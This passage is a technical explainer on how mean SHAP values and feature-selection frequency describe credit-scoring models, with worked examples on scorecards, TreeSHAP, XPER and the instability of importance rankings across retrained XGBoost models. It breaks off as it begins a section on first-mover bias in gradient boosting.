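# Mean SHAP values and selection frequency as explanations of credit-scoring models

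## Credit-scoring models and the questions asked of them

Lenders and researchers use mean SHAP values and selection frequency to explain credit-scoring models, which are statistical models that estimate the risk of default from data about an applicant or borrower. Both numbers describe a feature, which is an input to the model, such as income or the number of missed payments. A feature's mean SHAP value is, roughly, the average size of its contribution to the model's predictions. Its selection frequency is the share of repeated runs in which a selection procedure keeps it. People tend to call a feature that ranks near the top on both measures a "driver", but the word is ambiguous because it can mean a driver of the score, of default itself, or of a lender's decision to refuse one person.

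The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that regulates banks, reported in its autumn 2024 *Special topic* on artificial intelligence that most EU banks use AI for credit scoring. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) gives the EBA's figure as 54.12% as of November 2024. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) put the share of EU banks deploying AI of any kind, for uses from fraud detection to drafting documents, at 92%.

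The EBA counts regression as AI, so that majority may include many traditional models. Figures from the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, imply a much smaller number. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten banks using AI for credit scoring make up about 67% of the large banks that report such a use in production, which implies a total of only about fifteen. Definitions probably account for part of the gap. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI's impact on banking* that it is still unclear whether logistic regression, the traditional method, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

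### From past loans to a decision

A lender builds a credit-scoring model from past loans whose outcomes it already knows. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), for example, uses a public file of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. For each account, the file has 23 features covering personal details, facts about the account, and a history of payments and bills from April to September 2005. It also has a default label, which is 1 if the account defaulted in October 2005 and 0 if it did not. About 22% of the accounts (6,636) defaulted.

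The meaning of "risk" depends on the label chosen for the model. According to *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019), conventional American credit scores predict whether a consumer will be at least 90 days late on a payment within the next 24 months. About 34% of the consumers in the paper's sample, drawn from the files of the credit bureau Experian, were. The Taiwanese label covers trouble in the next month, so a feature could matter a good deal for predicting one label and little for the other.

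An algorithm then trains the model by adjusting the numbers inside it until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty that grows steeply for confident wrong predictions. The lender holds back some accounts (20% of them in the Taiwanese study) and tests the finished model on those, because a good fit to the training accounts is little evidence that the model will predict well on new ones.

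The model estimates an applicant's risk, and the lender sets a cut-off for refusal, such as a risk above 25%. The lender can lower the cut-off without changing the model. The cut-off does not always determine the decision. Banks told the ECB that their AI models support human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, where they sometimes automate the decision.

### Scorecards and boosted trees

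Conventional credit scores rest mainly on logistic regression, as far as outsiders can tell, since the companies that sell the scores keep their formulas private. Lenders often lay such a model out as a scorecard, a table that awards points for each feature. Underneath the points is a weighted sum on the scale of log-odds. The log-odds score is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of default, and logistic regression sets it equal to

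log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

where the x's are the features and the β's are the weights that training has found.

An invented scorecard with two features calculates the log-odds of default. It starts at −2.0, adds 0.7 for every missed payment in the past six months, and subtracts 0.02 for every thousand euros of annual income. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 euros scores −2.0 + 1.4 − 0.8 = −1.4, which corresponds to a default probability of about 20%. A third missed payment would raise the score to −0.7 and the probability to 33%, so a cut-off at 25% would separate the two cases. For a very safe borrower with a score of −4.0, an extra missed payment also adds 0.7 but raises the probability only from 1.8% to 3.6%. Because a missed payment always adds the same amount on the log-odds scale, the scale is convenient for dividing a prediction among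 features.

Gradient-boosted trees are more complex. A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups through a series of yes/no tests (was the September payment late? is the credit limit under 50,000?) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting starts with the same prediction for every borrower, fits a small tree to the errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's numbers to the scores. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this for as many rounds as the modeller has set. A borrower's final log-odds score is the starting value plus the sum of the trees' contributions. For example, if a new tree groups together ten borrowers who each have a predicted default probability of 20%, and four of them defaulted, the tree gives that group a positive number, which raises their scores.

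XGBoost is a widely used program for building models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The Taiwanese models in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* each add up 100 trees, and each tree puts a borrower through up to five tests before assigning a number. Nobody can read the effect of one more missed payment directly from such a model, because the effect depends on the rest of the borrower's file. Tree-based models were the main type of AI for credit scoring among the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues describe.

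In return, lenders get accuracy. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* cites a 2021 comparison by Bussmann and colleagues on 15,045 loans to small and medium-sized European firms, in which XGBoost reached 0.93 and logistic regression 0.81. The gap is large, though one dataset cannot show that it is typical. It helps explain why lenders accept models they cannot interpret, and why they then want a number for each feature.

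### One model, or many

Training a boosted model usually involves chance through two common settings. Row subsampling fits each tree to a random share of the borrowers, and column subsampling lets each tree use only a random share of the features. These random choices depend on the seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the run, while changing it generally gives a slightly different model. The Taiwanese study set both shares to 80% and trained 100 models that differed only in their seeds.

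Researchers also vary the data on purpose. A bootstrap sample is a dataset of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original rows, so some borrowers appear several times and others not at all. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set.

All of this produces many models, but usually only one scores a given applicant. None of the banks in the ECB's sample lets a credit-scoring model keep learning after deployment, so the model in use is a fixed formula until the bank replaces it. "The deployed model gives heavy weight to the September bill" is a claim about that formula. It can be false even if "Models trained this way usually give heavy weight to the September bill" is true, because the second claim is about a modelling procedure and the data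 it runs on. A single mean SHAP value, computed on one model, is evidence about the first kind of claim. Selection frequency can only be evidence about the second, because it is calculated from repeated runs.

### Why credit features overlap

Credit features carry overlapping information. If they didn't, one of the two kinds of claim would rarely be true without the other. The Taiwanese file has six monthly bill amounts, and someone who carries a balance of 50,000 Taiwan dollars in August will often have a similar one in September. It also has six monthly payment statuses, and a borrower who is three months behind in September was normally two months behind in August. Statisticians call features collinear when they are so strongly correlated that one can largely stand in for the other.

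Features sometimes overlap because one is calculated from another. The debt-to-income ratio, for example, is debt payments divided by income. A borrower who pays 1,000 euros a month on debts out of an income of 4,000 has a ratio of 25%. If the income drops to 2,500, the ratio rises to 40% although the debts have not changed. In a model that contains both income and the ratio, the pay cut changes both features. Credit bureaus also add summary variables, such as the worst payment status on any account in the last six months, which is one of the more than 200 variables in the Experian data that Albanesi and Vamossy used.

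Suppose a borrower's August bill is 50 and the September bill is 52, both in thousands. One model adds 0.01 to the log-odds per thousand of the August bill and ignores the September bill, for a contribution of 0.50. Another does the reverse and gets 0.52, and a third splits the weight evenly and gets 0.51. The three predictions for this borrower are practically the same, and if the two bills stay close for nearly everyone, no test of accuracy will distinguish the models, even though they weight the bills very differently.

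Real credit data seem to include many features that a model can do without. On loans from the American platform Lending Club, Schwartz and colleagues found that simpler models with ten features performed about as well as XGBoost with the full set, using 88.5% fewer features. Some of the discarded features may have been useless, but many probably carried information that was also in the ten that were kept.

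### Four people, four questions

Lenders and researchers offer mean SHAP and selection frequency as answers to at least four different questions, and often use the same ranking for several of them. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that knowing the most important factors in their model can help lenders tell borrowers what affects their scores and help economists build theories of why people default. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* recommends keeping features with unstable rankings out of explanations for regulators and customers, which seems to assume that features with stable rankings belong there.

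A model validator, who checks the model on the bank's behalf, asks what the deployed model relies on. Because that model is a fixed formula, the validator can answer by changing one input, holding the others constant and recording how the score changes. If the model uses the September bill and ignores the August bill, September is the right answer, even if retraining would have reversed the two. How often a feature is selected in other training runs is no evidence of whether the deployed model relies on it.

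A researcher may ask which features predict default or which cause it, and the two questions are easy to confuse. To show that a feature helps prediction, the researcher can train models with and without it and compare them on new borrowers, using enough samples that the result does not depend on a single split of the data. Showing that a feature causes default requires evidence of what happens when something changes the feature, from either an experiment or a natural experiment. For example, a missed payment may predict default because a lost job led to both. A lender who waived the payment would then prevent few defaults, however high the feature ranked in importance.

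A refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned them down. In some countries the law requires the lender to give reasons, and an average over thousands of other people is a poor source of them. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, marketing material for conventional American scores attributes about 35% of the variation in scores to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the credit history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit. Someone who has never missed a payment can't learn from the 35% figure why they were refused; their credit history may have been too short. Explaining the refusal requires that person's own data, the lender's cut-off, and a comparison with a case the lender would have accepted.

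A supervisor, the public official who oversees the bank, asks whether the lender can justify the model. The lender then needs evidence on the quality of the data, the model's performance with new borrowers, its behaviour over time and who can overrule it. A list of important features is one part of that evidence. When the ECB asked its 13 banks about this, most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, and one method they named was quantifying each input's contribution. Some could name the main risk drivers but could not explain the decision process in detail. The ECB found that the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice.

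## The SHAP value of a feature and its average over applicants

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between an applicant's prediction and a reference prediction, usually the average prediction for many applicants. The shares are calculated with a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players when some combinations of players win more than others. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to machine-learning models, as others had before them, and introduced the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They brought six existing methods under one definition and argued that only Shapley's rule gives the shares certain desirable properties.

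### The Shapley formula

In a credit-scoring model, the features are the players and the applicant's score is the winnings. The rule also needs a score for each set S that contains only some of the features, so we have to choose how to calculate one. This score, v(S), is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's own values and the remaining features have values from the background data, a collection of other applicants. The two main ways to fill in the remaining values are to draw them independently of the known features or to use values that are likely given the known ones. v is the average score of the background applicants when no feature is known, and the applicant's own score when all of them are.

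Now reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in v when it appears. The credit can depend on the order, so Shapley's rule averages over every possible order. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in v from revealing feature i when the features in S are already known. The first is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and in the rest it comes second, after each of the other two equally often.

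The trained model stays fixed throughout. Lundberg and Lee also describe an older method, Shapley regression values, which applies the same formula to models retrained for every subset of features. For the 23 features in the Taiwanese credit card file, that would mean training more than eight million models. The resulting values would also describe the modelling procedure rather than the deployed model.

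### A linear example

Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of default as

score = −2 + 1.5 × utilisation + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × income

where utilisation is the share of the credit limit in use and income is in thousands of euros a month. The background applicants average 0.4, 0.5 and 4 on the three features, which gives an average score of −3.0. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.9, two missed payments and an income of 3 scores −0.55. The SHAP values have to account for the difference of 2.45.

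If the unknown features are filled in independently of the known ones, revealing the missed payments replaces an average of 0.5 with the applicant's 2 and raises v by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The increase is the same whether or not the other two features are known, because a linear model adds up its features separately. Every order of revealing the features therefore gives the same credit, and the formula simplifies to φ = β(x − mean).

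| Feature | Weight β | Applicant | Mean | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| Income | −0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |

Income has a negative weight but a positive SHAP value, since this applicant earns less than average. The SHAP values are added to the average score, −3.0, not to the constant in the equation, −2. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the constant as the starting value for linear models, which must be a slip, because adding the SHAP values' total of 2.45 to −2 gives 0.45, while the applicant's score is −0.55.

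The starting point also depends on whom the lender puts in the background data. Suppose it uses only approved applicants, who average 0.3, 0.2 and 5. The average score is then −3.89, and the same applicant's SHAP values become 0.90, 1.44 and 1.00. Income now has a larger value than utilisation, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that papers should always report the reference and the treatment of absent features, because the numbers mean nothing without them. Albanesi and Vamossy report that they used a random sample of 100 observations as background to explain their predictions of consumer default.

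### When features interact

The order matters when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, suppose a model has two yes/no features, a recent missed payment and a nearly exhausted credit limit, and the reference applicant has neither. The score is 0 for the reference applicant, 1 with only the missed payment, 0.5 with only the nearly exhausted limit, and 2.5 with both.

| Order of revealing | Credit to missed payment | Credit to exhausted limit |
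|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Exhausted limit first | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Separately the two features would add 1.5, so the combination is worth an extra 1.0. Shapley's rule splits that extra equally, 0.5 to each.

The usual defence of an equal split is that the Shapley formula is the only rule with four properties, known as axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole distance, as 0.75, 1.2 and 0.5 add up to 2.45. Symmetry gives two features the same share if revealing either one always has the same effect on v. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs. Albanesi and Vamossy relied on linearity. Their model averages the predictions of a neural network and a set of boosted trees,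 so they computed SHAP values for each part and averaged those too.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of axioms, with consistency in place of linearity. A rule is consistent if a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known. Lundberg and Lee also claimed that consistency makes the symmetry axiom redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. A rule that always reveals the features in alphabetical order shows the problem. It is consistent and its shares still add up, but if two interchangeable features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2 only because of their names.

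So the equal split rests largely on symmetry, which is a sensible convention about fairness. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small model in which a fever and a cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division. That makes the rule intuitive, but nothing inside the model corresponds to "half an interaction", and a lender can't tell from two features' separate SHAP values that they matter mainly in combination.

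### What TreeSHAP computes

A direct calculation needs v for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, avoids this for models made of decision trees. When a tree tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. When the tree tests an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who took it. It tracks how many subsets of each size reach each final group, which lets it handle all the subsets in one pass through the tree.

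The running time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each feature. For the Taiwanese models, with 23 features and trees up to five tests deep, this replaces a factor of about 8.4 million with a factor of 25. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. A boosted model's score is a sum over trees, and because SHAP values are linear, the model's SHAP values are the sums of those for each tree.

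Their paper also shows why an earlier, quicker method fails, which credits features only in the order in which the tree tests them. In one small tree, the output is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree gives the same outputs plus 10 for any patient with a cough, and it tests for the cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the earlier method's credit for the cough falls from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second, even though the cough matters more there. The cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

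### From one applicant to an average

Researchers usually rank features by mean absolute SHAP. For feature j and n applicants it is

(|φⱼ₁| + |φⱼ₂| + … + |φⱼₙ|) / n

where φⱼₖ is the SHAP value of feature j for applicant k. Take four applicants under the linear model above, three with no missed payments and one with two. Their average is 0.5, so the first three have SHAP values of −0.4 and the fourth has +1.2. The mean absolute SHAP of missed payments is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2)/4 = 0.6.

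With their signs kept, the same four values add up to zero. This always happens in a linear model when the applicants being explained are also the background data, because the signed mean is β times the average of (x − mean), and differences from a mean cancel out. If the lender explains a different set of applicants, the signed mean is β times the difference between the two groups' feature averages, which is small when both groups are random samples from the same population.

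The cancellation also occurs in nonlinear models. Suppose the unknown features are filled in independently and the background applicants are the same people whose scores the lender explains. Explaining Anna's score by comparison with Ben's then gives the same numbers as explaining Ben's by comparison with Anna's, with the signs reversed. Every feature's signed mean over all such pairs is therefore zero, however complicated the model. A signed mean is informative only for a subgroup. For example, the average SHAP value of income among refused applicants, measured against all applicants, shows whether income tended to raise or lower their scores.

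The phrase "mean SHAP" could refer to either average. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) call the absolute version the norm in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, a study of car loans published in *Management Science*. Albanesi and Vamossy also use the absolute version, though they head their table of averages "SHAP Values over Time". A reader can often tell which average was used from the numbers, since a negative value means the signs were kept.

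In a linear model, mean absolute SHAP is the size of the weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean. It therefore depends on both the applicants and the model. If a bank stops accepting applications from people with missed payments, the mean absolute SHAP of missed payments drops to zero among its new applicants, even though the weight is still 0.8.

### Log-odds or probability

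SHAP values are in the units of the model output they divide. On the log-odds scale, the applicant in the linear example has values of 0.75, 1.2 and 0.5. On the probability scale, measured against a single reference applicant with average features, the prediction rises from 4.7% to 36.6%, and the SHAP values are 9.8, 15.4 and 6.6 percentage points. The proportions are almost the same, but the amount each feature adds now depends on the order in which the features are revealed. A missed payment adds more percentage points when the risk is already high, so a model with no interactions on the log-odds scale has them on the probability scale.

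The choice between log-odds and probability matters more for averages. In the invented scorecard, an extra missed payment added 0.7 to everyone's log-odds, but it raised a very safe borrower's risk by less than 2 percentage points and a riskier borrower's by 13. A mean on the log-odds scale weights these two shifts equally, while a mean on the probability scale gives the riskier borrower's shift more than seven times as much weight. A feature that mainly separates safe borrowers from very safe ones therefore tends to rank higher on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale.

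Both scales are valid. Log-odds suit logistic regression and boosted trees, whose parts add up on that scale, and they don't shrink the differences among safe borrowers. Probabilities are easier to read and closer to expected losses. Albanesi and Vamossy use probabilities, so their value of 0.072 for total debt balances in one of their models means that debt moved the predicted risk by 7.2 percentage points on average. That figure isn't comparable with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.072 in log-odds, which would be a very small effect.

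### Adding up related features

One applicant's SHAP values can be added because they are shares of a single total. The sum for the six monthly bills in the Taiwanese file is the bills' joint share of the prediction. Adding the values helps when features are collinear. For example, the earlier borrower has an August bill of 50 and a September bill of 52, and we can assume that both bills average 30, all in thousands. The August bill's SHAP value is 0.20 in the model that uses only that bill, and the September bill's is 0.22 in the model that uses only that one. In the model that splits the weight evenly, the values are 0.10 and 0.11. Either bill can look unimportant, depending on the model, but their sum is about 0.2 in all three models.

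The SHAP values of related features have to be added before taking the absolute value. Suppose a model adds 0.03 to the score per thousand of the September bill and subtracts 0.02 per thousand of the August bill. For a borrower whose bills are both 10 thousand above average, the SHAP values are +0.3 and −0.2, which together move the score by only 0.1. Taking absolute values first gives 0.5, five times the actual change. The order makes no difference if the related features always move the score in the same direction, but a model can easily learn weights of opposite sign for overlapping features.

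Albanesi and Vamossy grouped features with a correlation above 0.7 and summed the SHAP values within each group. Several of the top entries in their rankings are such groups, including total debt balances and the worst status on any account. The threshold is a judgement call, and a different one could change the ranking. The sum can also differ slightly from the value Shapley's formula would give the group as a single player, when two or more of its members interact jointly with a feature outside the group.

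### What the average hides

Suppose a bankruptcy flag adds 3 to the log-odds and 1% of applicants have it. The flag's mean is 0.01, so an applicant with the flag has a SHAP value of 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 and everyone else has −0.03. The mean absolute SHAP is 0.01 × 2.97 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 0.059. Suppose another flag, such as home ownership, adds only 0.4 but applies to half the applicants. Every applicant then has a SHAP value of +0.2 or −0.2, so the mean absolute SHAP is 0.2.

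The second flag's average is more than three times as large. Yet for someone who would otherwise score −3.0, the bankruptcy flag raises the predicted risk from 4.7% to 50%, while the other flag raises it to only 6.9%. The bankruptcy flag would get almost anyone refused, but the other would change the decision only for people already close to the cut-off.

For a yes/no feature in a linear model, mean absolute SHAP is 2p(1 − p) times the size of the effect, where p is the share of applicants with the feature. This factor is about 0.02 at p = 0.01 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. To match the evenly split flag, the bankruptcy flag would need an effect of about 10. Credit files contain many rare and serious events, such as bankruptcies, foreclosures and court judgments, and ranking features by mean absolute SHAP will tend to push all of them down.

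The average also leaves out the direction of the effect, and it can be the same for a feature that changes everyone's prediction a little and one that changes a few people's predictions a lot. The 2018 paper proposed a plot that avoids both problems by showing each person's SHAP value as a dot, coloured by the value of the feature. Albanesi and Vamossy published one for their twelve most important features or groups. A table can show some of the same information if it gives the largest SHAP values, or the mean among people who have the flag, next to the overall average.

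### Moving the score and getting it right

The definition of a SHAP value does not involve whether applicants defaulted. A feature that changes predictions at random can have a high mean absolute SHAP value, because the mean measures the size of the changes, not their accuracy. Hué and colleagues developed a measure of accuracy that uses the same formula, called XPER (explainable performance).

XPER divides a measure of the model's performance, such as AUROC, among the features instead of dividing a prediction. To treat a feature as absent, it replaces each borrower's value with values from other borrowers and keeps the borrower's outcome the same. With every feature absent, the scores are unrelated to the outcomes and AUROC is 0.5. In the paper's illustration, an AUROC of 0.78 splits into 0.50 + 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.04, so the first of the three features accounts for half of the improvement over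 guessing. A negative contribution means that the feature makes the predictions worse on that sample. Mean absolute SHAP can't show this because it is never negative.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear regression. A feature's contribution to R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, is proportional to its weight times its covariance with the outcome in the test data. Its mean absolute SHAP value is the absolute value of its weight times its average distance from the mean, a calculation that doesn't use the outcome data. Hué and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, and both features have a variance of 1. The model explains 50% of the variance, with 5 percentage points coming from x₁ and 45 from x₂, a ratio of one to nine. If the two features have the same distribution, their mean absolute SHAP values are in a ratio of one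 to three.

For a single borrower the two measures can even point in opposite directions. In the paper's *Appendices to "Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance"*, the researchers work out the relation for a model with one feature, an average prediction of zero, and squared error (with a minus sign) as the measure of performance. The feature's contribution to accuracy is

2eφ + φ² + V

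where φ is its SHAP value, e is the outcome minus the prediction, and V is the variance of the predictions. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and code outcomes as distances from that average, so that a defaulter counts as 0.8 and a repayer as −0.2. Let V be 0.02. If the model puts a borrower 0.3 above average, φ is 0.3 whatever happens next. If the borrower defaults, the feature's contribution to accuracy is 0.41. If the borrower repays, it is −0.19. Mean absolute SHAP records 0.3 both times.

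The car-loan study shows how much this matters on real data. The researchers randomly removed borrowers from a bank's loan records to set the default rate at 20%, which left 7,440 loans with ten features each. They trained an XGBoost model on 70% of the loans, and it had an AUROC of 0.75 on the rest. The amount borrowed accounted for about 40% of the improvement over guessing, but only 28% of the total mean absolute SHAP. The price of the car was more than twice as important by SHAP as by XPER. One possible reason is that the two features overlap heavily, with an average loan of about 11,500 euros for a 13,000 euro car, so the model may change scores based on the price even though the price adds little information beyond the loan amount.

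A flag for a recent credit event, which 2.2% of the borrowers had, ranked first by XGBoost's own measure, the average gain each time a tree splits on the feature. It ranked ninth out of ten by contribution to AUROC. Like the invented bankruptcy flag, it may be very informative about the few people who have it but add little overall.

The XPER ranking depends on the choice of performance measure. The amount borrowed and the time in the current job together explained at least 56% of the improvement on each of the seven measures, but the order of the other features varied much more. The price of the car ranked third for AUROC but last or second to last on most of the other measures, and it made the model worse at catching defaulters. When the researchers lowered the default rate to 5%, the price's contribution to catching defaulters fell below −60%. However, that model caught only about 1% of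 defaulters, so the percentages are shares of a very small number.

XPER, like SHAP, does not retrain the model. A contribution of 40% means that this model gets much of its accuracy from the amount borrowed. A lender that trained a new model without that feature might lose less accuracy than this suggests, because the new model could recover a good part of it from the price of the car, which would still be in the data.

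## Why importance rankings change when a model is retrained

SHAP and XPER each explain a single trained model. If a lender retrains the model, the ranking of features may change even if the new model predicts default just as well. How much the ranking changes depends on what the lender varies when retraining, and researchers who report stable rankings have varied quite different things.

| What varies | New model? | Example |
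|---|---|---|
| Seed | Yes, if training involves chance | A different random 80% of borrowers for each tree |
| Training rows | Yes | A bootstrap sample of the loans |
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Trees with three tests instead of five |
| Period | Yes, if the lender retrains | Adding last year's loans |
| Background data | No | Approved applicants only |
| Applicants explained | No | This year's applicants instead of last year's |

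Hyperparameters are settings that the modeller chooses before training, such as the number of trees.

When row and column subsampling are off, XGBoost has no random steps, so it builds the same model for every seed if the data and settings stay the same. A lender that retrained such a model with 100 seeds would get the same importance ranking each time. The lender couldn't conclude from this that the ranking is stable, because removing a few hundred borrowers from the training data might still reorder the features.

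Changing the background data or the applicants explained does not change the model's formula. If the ranking hardly changes under such changes, the lender has probably explained enough applicants to measure it well, but retraining the model could still produce a different ranking.

### A hundred models of the same card accounts

Luyun Lin and Yiqing Wang ran the Taiwanese experiment in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* to isolate the effect of the seed. Before training, they one-hot encoded the categorical features, giving each category its own yes/no flag. September's repayment status, for example, became separate flags for one month behind, two months behind and so on. The encoding turned the file's 23 features into 79.

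The 100 models performed almost identically, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781. That range is narrower than the standard error (about 0.008) of a single AUROC measured on 6,000 test accounts, so a lender would have had no practical reason to prefer one model to another.

Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by mean absolute SHAP. These five had the best average ranks:

| Feature | Rank (number of models) |
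|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st (96), 2nd (4) |
| Two months behind in September | 1st (4), 2nd (93), 3rd (3) |
| September bill | 3rd (56), 4th (39), 5th (5) |
| Amount paid in September | 3rd (29), 4th (49), 5th (17), 6th (3), 7th (2) |
| Amount paid in August | 4th (5), 5th (46), 6th (25), 7th (16), 8th (7), 9th (1) |

The bottom of the ranking was just as steady. A flag for being eight months behind in April came last in all 100 models. Ranks in the middle varied much more. The least stable feature was a flag for using revolving credit in August, which means carrying part of the balance over to the next month. It had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

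### Kendall's W

To put a number on this, Lin and Wang used Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings agree. For m models and n features it is

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank over all the models and the average of these totals. W is 1 if every model gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are random.

Suppose four models rank three features. All four rank income first, while the August and September bills each come second twice and third twice. The rank totals are 4, 10 and 10, with a mean of 8. The sum of squared deviations, S, is therefore 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, and Kendall's W is 12 × 24 / (16 × 24) = 0.75. The models are evenly split on the order of the two bills, so W for the bills alone is 0. Including income raises W to 0.75 without making the order of the bills any more consistent.

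With many features, Kendall's W can be close to 1 even when retraining reorders features of similar importance at random. If 80 features fell into eight blocks of ten, and the blocks always kept their order but each model shuffled the features within every block at random, W would still be about 0.98.

Lin and Wang found a Kendall's W of 0.98 for all 79 features, 0.93 for the top five, and 0.34 for the six whose ranks varied most. With 100 models, W is almost equal to the average rank correlation between two models, so 0.34 means that two models typically agreed only weakly on the order of those six. The p-value below 0.001 that Lin and Wang report for the full ranking only rules out completely random rankings, and the same test easily rules those out for the six unstable features too.

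A study can also report a high W without retraining the model. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, report a W of 0.9912 for an XGBoost model that detects payment fraud, and call it suitable for regulatory documentation. They kept the model fixed and ranked its features on 30 random samples of 200 test transactions. The result suggests that 200 transactions are enough to measure this model's ranking, which is useful to a validator, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would change if the model were retrained.

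### Six chosen features and 58 flags

Lin and Wang conclude that features of middling importance have unstable ranks. This is plausible, but their W of 0.34 is a poor estimate of the instability, because they chose the six features whose ranks varied most. Six random features from the middle of the list would probably have had a higher W. The chosen six also had similar average ranks, between 24 and 37, and W tends to be low for features ranked close together because small changes can reorder them.

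The top of the ranking may be a little less stable than 0.93 suggests. In the table above, the second places add up to only 97 and the third places to 88. If the counts are right, at least one feature outside the top five must have ranked second in some models, but its average rank was too low for it to be included in the calculation.

One-hot encoding affects the results even more. Judging by the number of categories in the data, about 58 of the 79 features must be repayment flags, many of them extremely rare. Only two of the 30,000 accounts were eight months behind in April, and XGBoost's default settings do not allow a split that isolates fewer than four accounts for a yes-or-no outcome. If Lin and Wang kept that default, no tree could use this flag, and its SHAP value was exactly zero in every model. Its last place is then stable only because the software breaks ties the same way each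 time.

About half of all accounts used revolving credit in any given month, and many of them probably did so for several months in a row, so the flags for neighbouring months can substitute for the August revolving-credit flag. A retrained model can shift weight among them with little loss of accuracy. Summing each borrower's SHAP values for all the repayment flags before taking absolute values would probably have given a much steadier result. It might also have moved the credit limit out of first place, since the limit is a single number while repayment history is spread over 58 flags.

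The experiment shows that changing the random seed alone can move a feature dozens of places in the importance ranking, even when the models are equally accurate. It covers one dataset and one set of hyperparameters, and it doesn't test the effect of new training data.

### Equally good models

Different models can have practically the same predictive performance. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. To define one, a researcher has to choose a tolerance, such as an AUROC within 0.01 of the best model's.

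The earlier models that each relied on a different bill had different SHAP values, but the SHAP values of equally good models can differ much more. Suppose one model adds 0.01 to the log-odds for every thousand of the September bill. A second model also adds 0.03 for every thousand by which the August bill exceeds the September bill. Suppose a borrower's bills are 50 thousand in August and 51 thousand in September, and each month's bill averages 30 thousand across the background applicants.

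| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Bills' contribution to the score | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SHAP value of the August bill | 0 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of the September bill | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Sum of the two SHAP values | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The scores differ by only 0.03. If the extra term were three times as large, the August bill's SHAP value would rise to 1.80 and the score would fall by another 0.06. As with the earlier models, it would be very hard to distinguish these models using data on defaults.

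These are interventional SHAP values, which fill in unknown features independently of the known ones. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that when features depend on each other, such values can in principle differ without limit between similar models. In practice, training methods that penalise large weights limit these differences. The paper also finds that explaining dependent features as a group makes the results much more stable, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

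### First-mover bias

The existence of equally good models does not explain why boosting lands on one of them in one run and on another in the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a mechanism that works as follows:

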